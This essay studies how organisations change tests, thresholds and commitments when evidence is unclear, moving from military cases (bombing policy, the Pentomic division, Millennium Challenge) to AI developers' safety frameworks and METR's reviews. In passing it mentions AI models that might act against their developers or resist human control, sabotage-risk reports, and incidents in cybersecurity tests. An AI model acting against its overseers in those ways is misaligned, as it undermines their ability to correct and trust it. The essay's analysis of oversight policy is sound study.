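The new goal also needed evidence that the photographs could not supply. Butt's finding that bombers were missing factories did not show that destroying houses would shorten the war. In March 1942 Cherwell estimated that bombing could make about a third of all Germans homeless by mid-1943, but two other government scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought his figures were five or six times too high. As War on the Rocks points out, nobody quite knew what damaging German morale meant, and German raids seemed to have strengthened British morale. The radio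 aids corrected the method, whereas the turn to cities was mostly a change of goal and had much weaker evidence behind it.

### The Pentomic division

In the late 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions for nuclear war and soon had to reorganise them again. Commanders wanted to mass their troops to win battles, but massed troops were an ideal nuclear target. According to Army Times' *Should the Army bring back the Pentomic Division* (2025), the Army therefore built its divisions from self-contained units that could gather to fight and then disperse. Each "Pentomic" infantry division had five of these units, called battle groups, instead of three regiments, and fewer than 14,000 men, down from about 17,000.

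The army had financial as well as tactical reasons for the change. President Eisenhower was relying on nuclear weapons to hold down defence spending, and most of the funds went to the air force and navy. The army could make a better case for the remaining money if it looked ready for atomic war. This resembles the British case, and *Military Magic*, Kuo's dissertation, uses the Pentomic division as another test of the theory.

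*The Pentomic Transition* describes a 1953 army exercise in which eight volunteers crouched in trenches 2,000 metres from a 51.5-kiloton nuclear explosion and survived. Two brigades then attacked towards the site of the blast. The exercise gave the army reasonable evidence that dug-in soldiers could live through a nearby explosion, but little evidence about whether a general could command five scattered battle groups at once.

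In practice he struggled to do so. The army had removed battalion headquarters, so each battle group's colonel directed his companies himself, and the division's commander had too many units reporting directly to him. The radios and armoured carriers needed for dispersed fighting were scarce. In 1961 the army approved a replacement called ROAD, which brought back battalions and grouped them under brigades. That same year, troops received the Davy Crockett, a launcher that could throw a small nuclear warhead just 1.25 miles. Bacevich's history shows one on its cover as a symbol of the Pentomic era.

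The Pentomic division never saw combat, so nobody knows how badly it would have fought. The Kennedy administration also wanted an army that could fight without nuclear weapons, and might have replaced the division even if it had worked well. The reversal was probably still right, because peacetime experience had exposed the division's command problems. But the army had reorganised its divisions twice within about eight years, and it could have found many of the same problems by first trying the design thoroughly on a few divisions. War on the Rocks notes that the army also worked out techniques for fighting on a limited atomic battlefield, and these could remain useful after the division was gone.

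Constant reorganisation can also crowd out thinking. Tuck (2023), who accepts Kuo's account of British armour, cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's finding that people who manage complicated systems well tend to make fewer changes, ask "why" more often and test their hypotheses more rigorously.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

An organisation can also protect a new doctrine by changing the test. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game that combined computer simulation with real troops and cost about $250 million. The command was testing several new concepts, including effects-based operations, which General Mattis withdrew at the same command six years later. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led Red, an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf, against the American side, Blue.

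Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them. When Blue's fleet approached, he attacked it with massed cruise missiles and small boats, and the computers recorded 16 American ships sunk. The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They later told Red to leave some of its air defences exposed and not to fire on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through and complained publicly that the organisers had scripted the result.

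The organisers had a serious defence, because thousands of real soldiers and marines had come to practise landings and were available only briefly. General Peter Pace, the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, argued that leaving a force idle for 13 days because it had been destroyed on the first day would waste most of the experiment. Others said that the simulation had placed the ships unrealistically close to Red's coast.

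That is a good reason to refloat the fleet. A restart lets everyone learn more, and the first defeat stays on the record. But that reason does not justify the later restrictions on Red, at least if the command wanted to know whether its concepts worked against an enemy who fought back. Troops can practise a landing against an opponent who isn't allowed to shoot, but their success is not evidence that the landing would succeed in war. The command later conceded in its own report that the controllers had restricted Red until the ending was scripted and Blue's victory assured. If the organisers had announced beforehand which phases were training and which were tests, the exercise could have served both purposes.

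### New manuals, old habits

Sometimes an army rewrites its doctrine but keeps fighting the way it did before. Austin Long's *The Soul of Armies* (2016) compares how the US Army, the US Marine Corps and the British Army fought insurgents. It argues that an army's culture, formed in its early wars and passed on through its schools, shapes what it does in the field far more than its manuals do.

Vietnam is the clearest example. In the early 1960s President Kennedy pressed the US Army to take guerrilla warfare seriously, and the army produced manuals that discussed protecting civilians and separating them from insurgents. Once in Vietnam, it mostly tried to find large enemy units and destroy them with firepower. Some marines in the same war lived in villages alongside local militia. Long attributes the difference to the Marine Corps's history of small wars in the Caribbean and Central America,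 and to the army's idea of a proper war, which came from the Civil War and the two world wars.

The comparison is useful because the two services had similar written guidance and fought the same enemy, but it has limits. The marines worked in the northern provinces, where much of the population lived along the coast, and only a small fraction of marines joined the village programme. The army historian Andrew Birtle also thinks critics exaggerate the gap between doctrine and practice, because the manuals had always called for fighting enemy units as well as protecting civilians. A commander who faced regiments of North Vietnamese regulars could follow the manual and still spend most of his time on large battles.

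If Long is broadly right, a new manual can do harm even when its advice is good. Politicians who asked for change may stop asking once they receive a document that appears to provide it, while the soldiers' habits stay the same.

### Correction, churn, lowered aims and paper change

The cases differ in what the organisation changed and what it had learned before changing it, though none of these scholars sorts them this way.

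| Kind of change | What the organisation alters | Example | What it had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Its method, while the goal stays the same | Retraining before Second Alamein; radio aids for bombers | Why the old method was failing |
| Churn | Its method, and then again soon afterwards | The Pentomic division and its replacement | Too little, before the first change, about whether the new method worked |
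| Lowered aims | The goal or the test, so that the same performance counts as success | Cities in place of factories; restrictions on Red | That it could not meet the original standard |
| Paper change | The written rule, while practice stays the same | Counterinsurgency manuals before Vietnam | That outsiders wanted a change |

An organisation can be right to lower its aim. An air force that can't hit a factory should stop claiming that it can, and a more modest goal may be worth pursuing for its own sake. But the organisation then has to defend the new goal with evidence about that goal, which the air force largely failed to do for morale.

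A single reform can also contain more than one of these changes. Gee would have been worth adopting whether the bombers were aiming at factories or cities, so its success doesn't support the choice of cities. The second Pentomic reorganisation corrected the first, though together the two were churn. Someone who has to accept or reject a reform as a whole may approve a bad goal because it came with a good instrument.

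## What have AI developers changed when their tests stopped giving clear answers?

Anthropic has published the fullest record of how a developer revises a safety framework, because it keeps old versions online and gives a reason for most changes in a changelog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version in less than three years. The table sorts the main changes by whether Anthropic altered the test, the threshold or the commitment. Anthropic does not use these categories.

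| Version | Main change | Layer | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An argued case replaces tests chosen in advance; the fixed safety buffer goes | Test | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and nobody can predict the right buffer |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive alone no longer triggers stricter safeguards | Threshold | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not call for them |
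| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold for state programmes; AI-research threshold split in two | Threshold | To clarify which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Commitment | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threat comes from users |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The most demanding safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Commitment | Unclear tests, slow governments, and requirements that one company can hardly meet alone |
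| 3.1, April 2026 | AI-research threshold defined by the pace of AI progress | Threshold | Readers found the old wording ambiguous |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons narrowed to models that replace scarce experts | Threshold | To match the threat more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI-research threshold no longer met if overall progress is steady or slowing | Threshold | The start of runaway acceleration had proved hard to define |

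Anthropic attributed only two of these eight changes to problems with its tests. It responded by changing the tests in October 2024 and, in February 2026, by changing what it had promised to do.

### October 2024: an argument in place of a checklist

The first version of the policy required Anthropic to run evaluations it had specified in advance and repeat them every three months. It also required a sixfold buffer below each threshold, so that a model should still be below the threshold if the company scaled up its effective compute by a factor of six. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods.

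After a year, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with better ones without amending the policy, although the policy arguably required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests had never been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

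Anthropic dealt with these lapses partly by relaxing its rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than well. It dropped the buffer because the science was too immature to determine how large it should be. It also replaced the requirement to run particular tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, explaining that the best tests changed so often that having its board approve them in advance was impractical.

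Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the buffer was a problem with the test, since no developer had a reliable way to predict what a model six times larger could do. Dropping it also freed the company from a requirement it had failed to meet, which would look suspicious without that explanation.

The affirmative case also moved the burden of proof, because a developer that has to argue for a model's safety can't clear it with an unclear result. Under a fixed test, a low enough score clears the model even if the test is poor. But outsiders find a rule that requires such an argument harder to check than a fixed test.

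### May 2025: safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic applied the new rule within months. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which it had designed mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with biological or chemical weapons. It took this precautionary step, described earlier, because its tests had not shown whether the model was past the threshold.

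Anthropic treated an unclear result as if it were positive, and left the test, the threshold and the commitment unchanged. This was possible because Anthropic found it could put the safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. The safeguards were largely classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, plus better protection against theft.

Anthropic had narrowed its theft protections that same month. From 14 May, its security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal a model. The company argued that the biological danger came from many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that got past the filters than through theft. No test result supported or contradicted this argument.

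The precaution also had a large gap, which Anthropic disclosed fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with models for training. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed.

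Anthropic later had a model read every message people sent on these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did no harm, but it weakens the case for treating precaution as a complete answer to a failed test, because a developer that can't show its model is incapable of helping with a weapon relies entirely on its safeguards, and Anthropic had not checked that they were on.

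### Opus 4.5 and 4.6: rule-outs become subjective

Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for AI research, which it had split into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks from such a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

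In late 2025, Anthropic could still say that Claude Opus 4.5 was below this level, but it had less and less evidence to support that. In February 2026 it reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6, but admitted that ruling out the threshold now took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". One of these assessments was the staff survey that METR criticised.

Anthropic responded with a new commitment that did not depend on the doubtful verdict. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the sabotage risk of every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February. A developer can establish that a model is "more capable than Opus 4.5" much more easily than that it is "able to replace a junior researcher", because it only has to compare two models it already has. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that crossing the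 threshold would have required, without having to decide whether the model had crossed it.

As an outside reviewer, METR (2026) examined both the published version and a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and expected the published version to change to match the revision.

### Version 3.0 and the "zone of ambiguity"

Two weeks after the sabotage report, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had originally planned that when a model crossed a threshold, it would apply its safeguards, publish its evidence and use that evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Anthropic now wrote that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had passed them, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity".

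Unclear tests were one of three reasons for the rewrite. The second was that governments had moved slowly and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

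Under the previous policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 divided this promise into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

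Anthropic still makes two conditional promises. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their standard, delaying development if necessary. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors can do, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know this.

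The unclear tests explain less of this change than their prominence in the announcement suggests. Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold gives a developer no reason to think the safeguards beyond it are too strict. In May 2025, Anthropic had the same kind of doubt and applied the safeguards anyway. The difference in 2026 was the expected burden, because Anthropic could manage the ASL-3 safeguards but might not have been able to manage those at the next level. The unclear tests mattered indirectly, because Anthropic could not use them to persuade anyone else to share that burden.

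Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models, its safeguards and the overall danger. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though the goals are not binding. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors would create the same risk anyway, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Version 3.2, in April, gave the trust the power to demand an outside review.

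### New wording for two thresholds

Over the next five months Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds, one of them twice.

| Threshold | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Novel biological and chemical weapons | AI that can "significantly help" threat actors | AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| AI research | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | "Double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, with even greater acceleration likely to follow |

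The new weapons wording, from May, includes a test case in which a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities wants a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Without AI, or with only the best models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do the whole job without such a specialist.

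A model that made an existing weapons scientist three times as productive, but could not replace one, would probably have counted as significant help under the old wording, though it doesn't meet the new one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that its own models might give significant uplift to the relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz accepts replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path.

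The change had a limited immediate effect on safeguards. For a model past this threshold, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and will share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. It calls for security that can stop well-funded attackers only in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic said it adopted the new wording because it tracked the threat better, and did not cite a failed test.

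For AI research, Anthropic said in April that its old wording, "doubling the rate of progress", could refer either to how fast AI improves or to how much work each researcher gets done. Anthropic chose the speed of improvement and said the substance had not significantly changed, but its changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to reflect what it had meant.

The two readings are a long way apart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work before AI as a whole improves twice as fast:

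1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
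3. The easiest discoveries go first. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more, perhaps ten times the labour.

Cotra stresses that these rough assumptions are uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, AI would double researchers' output long before it doubled the pace of progress, so the reading Anthropic chose sets a much higher bar.

In July Anthropic settled another unclear case, deciding that AI would not meet the threshold if it only kept progress at its usual pace. If easy ideas ran out and progress would have slowed to half that pace without AI, AI would be doubling the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the trend would show no acceleration. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next, and a steady trend gives less reason to expect that.

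Under the current text, AI progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. If AI normally improved ninefold in a year, measured in effective compute, doubling the pace would mean improving about 81-fold in a year, as much as in two ordinary years.

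This version took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models as they stood on 15 July.

### The August 2026 risk report

By then, most of the relevant tests could no longer show that a model was below the AI-research threshold. METR (2026) had the same difficulty in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had made poor choices on an open-ended research task and the results fitted the existing trend.

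The measures that had not saturated gave mixed results. Anthropic scores its models on how well they could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, below the 54.8% of the earlier Mythos Preview, although Mythos 5 had generally beaten an early version of Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. An unreleased model known only as Model 2 scored 62.8%, but it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a broad index of benchmark results, a lead Mowshowitz estimates at about a month of progress.

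In its review of the February report, METR asked for a better survey and for leading indicators, meaning measurements that change before the finished models do. In August, Anthropic cited leading indicators and said they suggested that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two.

Anthropic opened the report by explaining how it had reworded both thresholds, so readers at least knew that the standard had changed. It also raised two risk ratings without new evidence that its models were more dangerous. After finding the gap in its biological filters, it changed its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". It made the same change to its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised this rating to allow for uncertainty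 after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic asked a Claude model with access to internal documents and messages to check the misalignment section for omissions. The model judged the draft largely faithful, but its objections included that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. The model was not an independent reviewer, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could have demanded one, had not done so when the report came out.

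### METR's second review

METR got much better access for its second review. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers, though it did not test those models itself. METR also read the private version of the August report, where Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

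METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, so "less than a factor of 2" was true but misleading. METR judged it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

In its wider assessment of the situation in October, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the benchmark index, the ratio was about 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and different assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow in the months before October 2025, which may make the later speed-up look bigger.

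Cotra, who had no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether it had depends on how one reads the policy. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the other 20% of the speed-up would have brought it to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The actual pace is then only about 1.6 times the pace without AI, which falls short of double on the first of Anthropic's two comparisons. But the policy also accepts a doubling that is only in substantial part due to automation, which suggests that AI need not account for all of it. Even after two rounds of clarification, people who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

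### November 2026: a threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's change of mind first appeared in investor documents, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through three versions of the prospectus and through the system card, or technical description, of the company's newest model.

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
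| 26 October | It has not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This makes sense because by the time finished models show that progress has accelerated, the research that produced them is over and it is too late for precautions to cover it. In the 2 November version of the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards.

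The company's estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in a system card in late September to about 1.7 in a later one, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's figure of 1.9 came from adding newer internal models to the same kind of analysis. Given this rapid rise, the company could reasonably have expected its estimate to pass two.

But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also had METR leave out forecasts for future models, among other material. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

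Anthropic reached this verdict without changing the threshold or the commitment. In February, with its tests saturated, it had relied on employees' opinions to conclude that it was below the threshold for AI research. In November it relied on forecasts, rather than ordinary tests, to conclude that it had met a differently worded threshold.

### What followed from the determination

Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and "eyes on everything", which means logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for threats from people or models. Anthropic also aims to become better at finding weaknesses in its filters than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this last goal for its biological weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months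 ahead of schedule and a month before it declared the threshold met.

None of this requires the company to stop. The policy does require an outside review if a risk report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold and the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. It is unclear whether this requirement already applies, because Anthropic based its determination on future models and says Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold.

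The most costly steps came later, and the policy did not require them. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model and wrote that the company had begun working with outside evaluators who have access like that of employees. He presents the pause and other measures as first steps towards legislation that he wants for the whole industry. Version 3.1 of the policy had stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it to.

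The policy's wording does not yet reflect these events. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. It published the first version as a draft in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The draft had four risk levels and covered persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. In the 2025 version, OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels and moved persuasion from the framework to its usage rules and other policies. It did not cite a failed test as a reason for these changes.

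In the same revision, OpenAI changed a commitment so that it may now relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It must say so publicly and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Competition was the reason, as with Anthropic's version 3.0, but Anthropic also cited unclear tests and OpenAI did not.

When OpenAI faced an unclear test, it acted much as Anthropic had. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI did this without changing the text of its framework.

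Google DeepMind built its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, around early-warning tests. It sets them to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level, so a triggered test is a reason to look more closely and prepare, even without proof that the model is dangerous. An imprecise test can still be useful for this if it does not miss the warning signs altogether. In the third version, from September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a harmful scale and extended its coverage of models that might resist human control, but these changes did not repair tests that had stopped working.

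## How can a justified revision be told from moving the goalposts?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its critics argued about whether the company had fixed a badly designed rule or escaped one that was about to become burdensome, and about how outsiders could tell. Few of them thought it should have kept the promise to the letter.

### Karnofsky's case for flexible commitments

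Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. Williams and Freund credit him with leading the work on version 3.0. He had pushed for the change for about a year, and he describes it mainly as fixing design flaws. In his view, the models had not suddenly become dangerous, and the lack of regulation was already known.

Karnofsky's main argument is that severe consequences distort risk assessment. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to protect that model against state-backed hackers. He thinks the company could have done so only by pausing, perhaps for years. He also expected the public to gain little from a pause, because the evidence of danger would probably be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to stop. He felt enormous pressure inside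 the company to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think his colleagues made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted them to be able to report a high risk without shutting down the company.

Karnofsky also thinks that people who find a rule unreasonable will satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. Anthropic's security work is a milder case, in which a rule may have misdirected effort. The old policy focused on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and staff worked hard to limit how fast data could leave the company's network. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew effort away from duller improvements that would have stopped more kinds of attack.

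In Karnofsky's account, the policy worked best when it set a goal that was hard but possible. Filters to block requests for help with weapons needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have made them so robust without a public commitment. The goals for the next level were too remote to have this effect. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came.

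He concludes that a developer should make a firm promise only when it is confident the promise will still look wise later. He always expected the first policy to change a great deal, and says he would have proposed something far less ambitious in 2023 if he had known people would treat it as sacred. He wants readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a rule is dishonourable. He also thinks it was better to revise early, since a company that revises a rule only when it is about to bind teaches its competitors that they can do the same.

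The argument about distorted assessments is persuasive, but it also applies to revisions. If the consequences of crossing a threshold can bias the employees who assess a model, they can also bias those who decide whether the threshold was sensible. The change Anthropic made relieved the pressure on its assessors, but it is also the change that this pressure would have led Anthropic to want.

### What the critics think Anthropic lost

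Many of the replies appear in a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He is glad that Anthropic admitted in advance that it would not keep the promise, but he thinks a company should face consequences for breaking its word even when that is the right decision. Karnofsky sees the angry reaction to the change as a sign that people had become too rigid about these policies. Mowshowitz answers that the prospect of such anger was the only thing enforcing them.

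Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. According to Mowshowitz, Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and says that the company gained from this because it quietened objections to its work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, added that Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit staff and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. In his view, the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions turn unfavourable.

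Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He wrote that many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024, and much of the original text, had made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. But he disagreed that the promises had made regulation less likely, because he said they were meant to show that such rules could work and so help get them into law.

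Karnofsky can fairly reply that the promise did not yet apply, since no model had crossed the thresholds. But he also reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Such a promise is easy to keep while models are weak, so keeping it in the early years is poor evidence that the company would keep it later. If a company withdraws the promise as its models near the thresholds, the public loses most of the protection it offered, even though the company never failed to act when a threshold was crossed.

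Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first and came to favour it on balance. They compare three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind its competitors.
- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause in the old policy, which allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. This would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added.
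- It could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else in return. They think this was the best of the three.

The escape clause also means that Anthropic gave up less than the press suggested. The clause covered only an "extreme emergency" in the first version, but the company broadened it in the second. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

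Williams and Freund still worry that if Anthropic admits to high risk in a report and then justifies going ahead, it will not show the world that it takes the danger seriously, as a pause would have. They also worry that other companies may copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. They think Anthropic could, with little sacrifice, have made more unconditional promises, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or requiring board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of capability.

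The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want Anthropic to reverse the change, and they argue that weaker pause pledges at several companies have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet they gave Anthropic's framework a B−, the highest mark of the nine companies they graded. Chris Painter of METR is concerned that, without a fixed threshold that sets off an alarm, danger could rise slowly and never reach a point where anyone feels obliged to act.

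Much of this dispute is about motive. Outsiders can observe what a company changed, when it did so and what reasons it gave, but not its motives.

### Lakatos on saving a theory

Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem. A scientist whose theory fails a test can nearly always save it by changing some other assumption, and this is sometimes the right thing to do. Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good changes from bad ones. A good change predicts something new that could turn out to be false. Lakatos called a series of changes progressive if some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away results that scientists already have.

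Astronomy has two good examples. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Both times, he risked being proved wrong by observation. Defending Vulcan by adding that it was impossible to see would have removed that risk.

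Developers usually defend a revision to a safety policy with a factual claim, which other people can sometimes test. Karnofsky predicted that lighter consequences would make it easier for Anthropic to be honest about risk. The evidence so far supports his prediction. In August the company raised two of its risk ratings and disclosed several embarrassing failures, and in November it announced that it had met its AI-research threshold. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the new risk reports would be worth much, wrote in August that he had been wrong and that Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose.

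Other factors could explain the better reports. The models had become more capable by November, METR was examining the company's data, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Better reports may also reduce risk by less than a pause would have. But Karnofsky's claim was testable, because a run of bland reports would have counted against it.

Anthropic took a similar risk with one of its measures of AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the company thinks a model that scores about 85% on a test of real problems from its own research could fully substitute for its research staff. Its best model had scored 62.8%. If a later model scores 90% and Anthropic then decides that the test is too easy, everyone will be able to see that it rejected the test after a model passed. By contrast, Anthropic said it reworded its novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", which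 doesn't commit the company to any result that could prove that reason wrong.

The comparison with science has limits. Lakatos thought that a theory could recover after doing badly for a long time, so historians might have to wait decades to judge it. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, no one can use the standard to decide when to give up on a theory. A developer can't wait that long, because it has to decide before it releases a model. It may also have good reason to tighten a rule as a precaution, without predicting anything new. And people rely on a developer's commitments in a way they don't rely on a physicist's continued belief in a theory. Some decided to join or support Anthropic partly because of what they thought it had promised.

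Thresholds also reflect judgements about how much risk is acceptable. Two people can agree that a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster but disagree about whether that is too much, and no experiment will settle that disagreement.

### Choosing among five tests

A developer can move the goalposts without anyone being dishonest. Suppose it has a dangerous model and five independent tests, each of which wrongly clears such a model 10% of the time, and it will release the model if any one test clears it. The chance that all five tests catch the danger is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that the developer releases the model is about 41%.

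The calculation is the same if the developer runs the tests one at a time. The first test flags the model, and staff find a plausible flaw in the test, as they can with almost any test. They run a second, find a flaw in that too, and continue until a test clears the model. A single replacement raises the chance of a false clearance from 10% to 19%. The staff may sincerely believe each criticism, but they never look for flaws in the test that clears the model.

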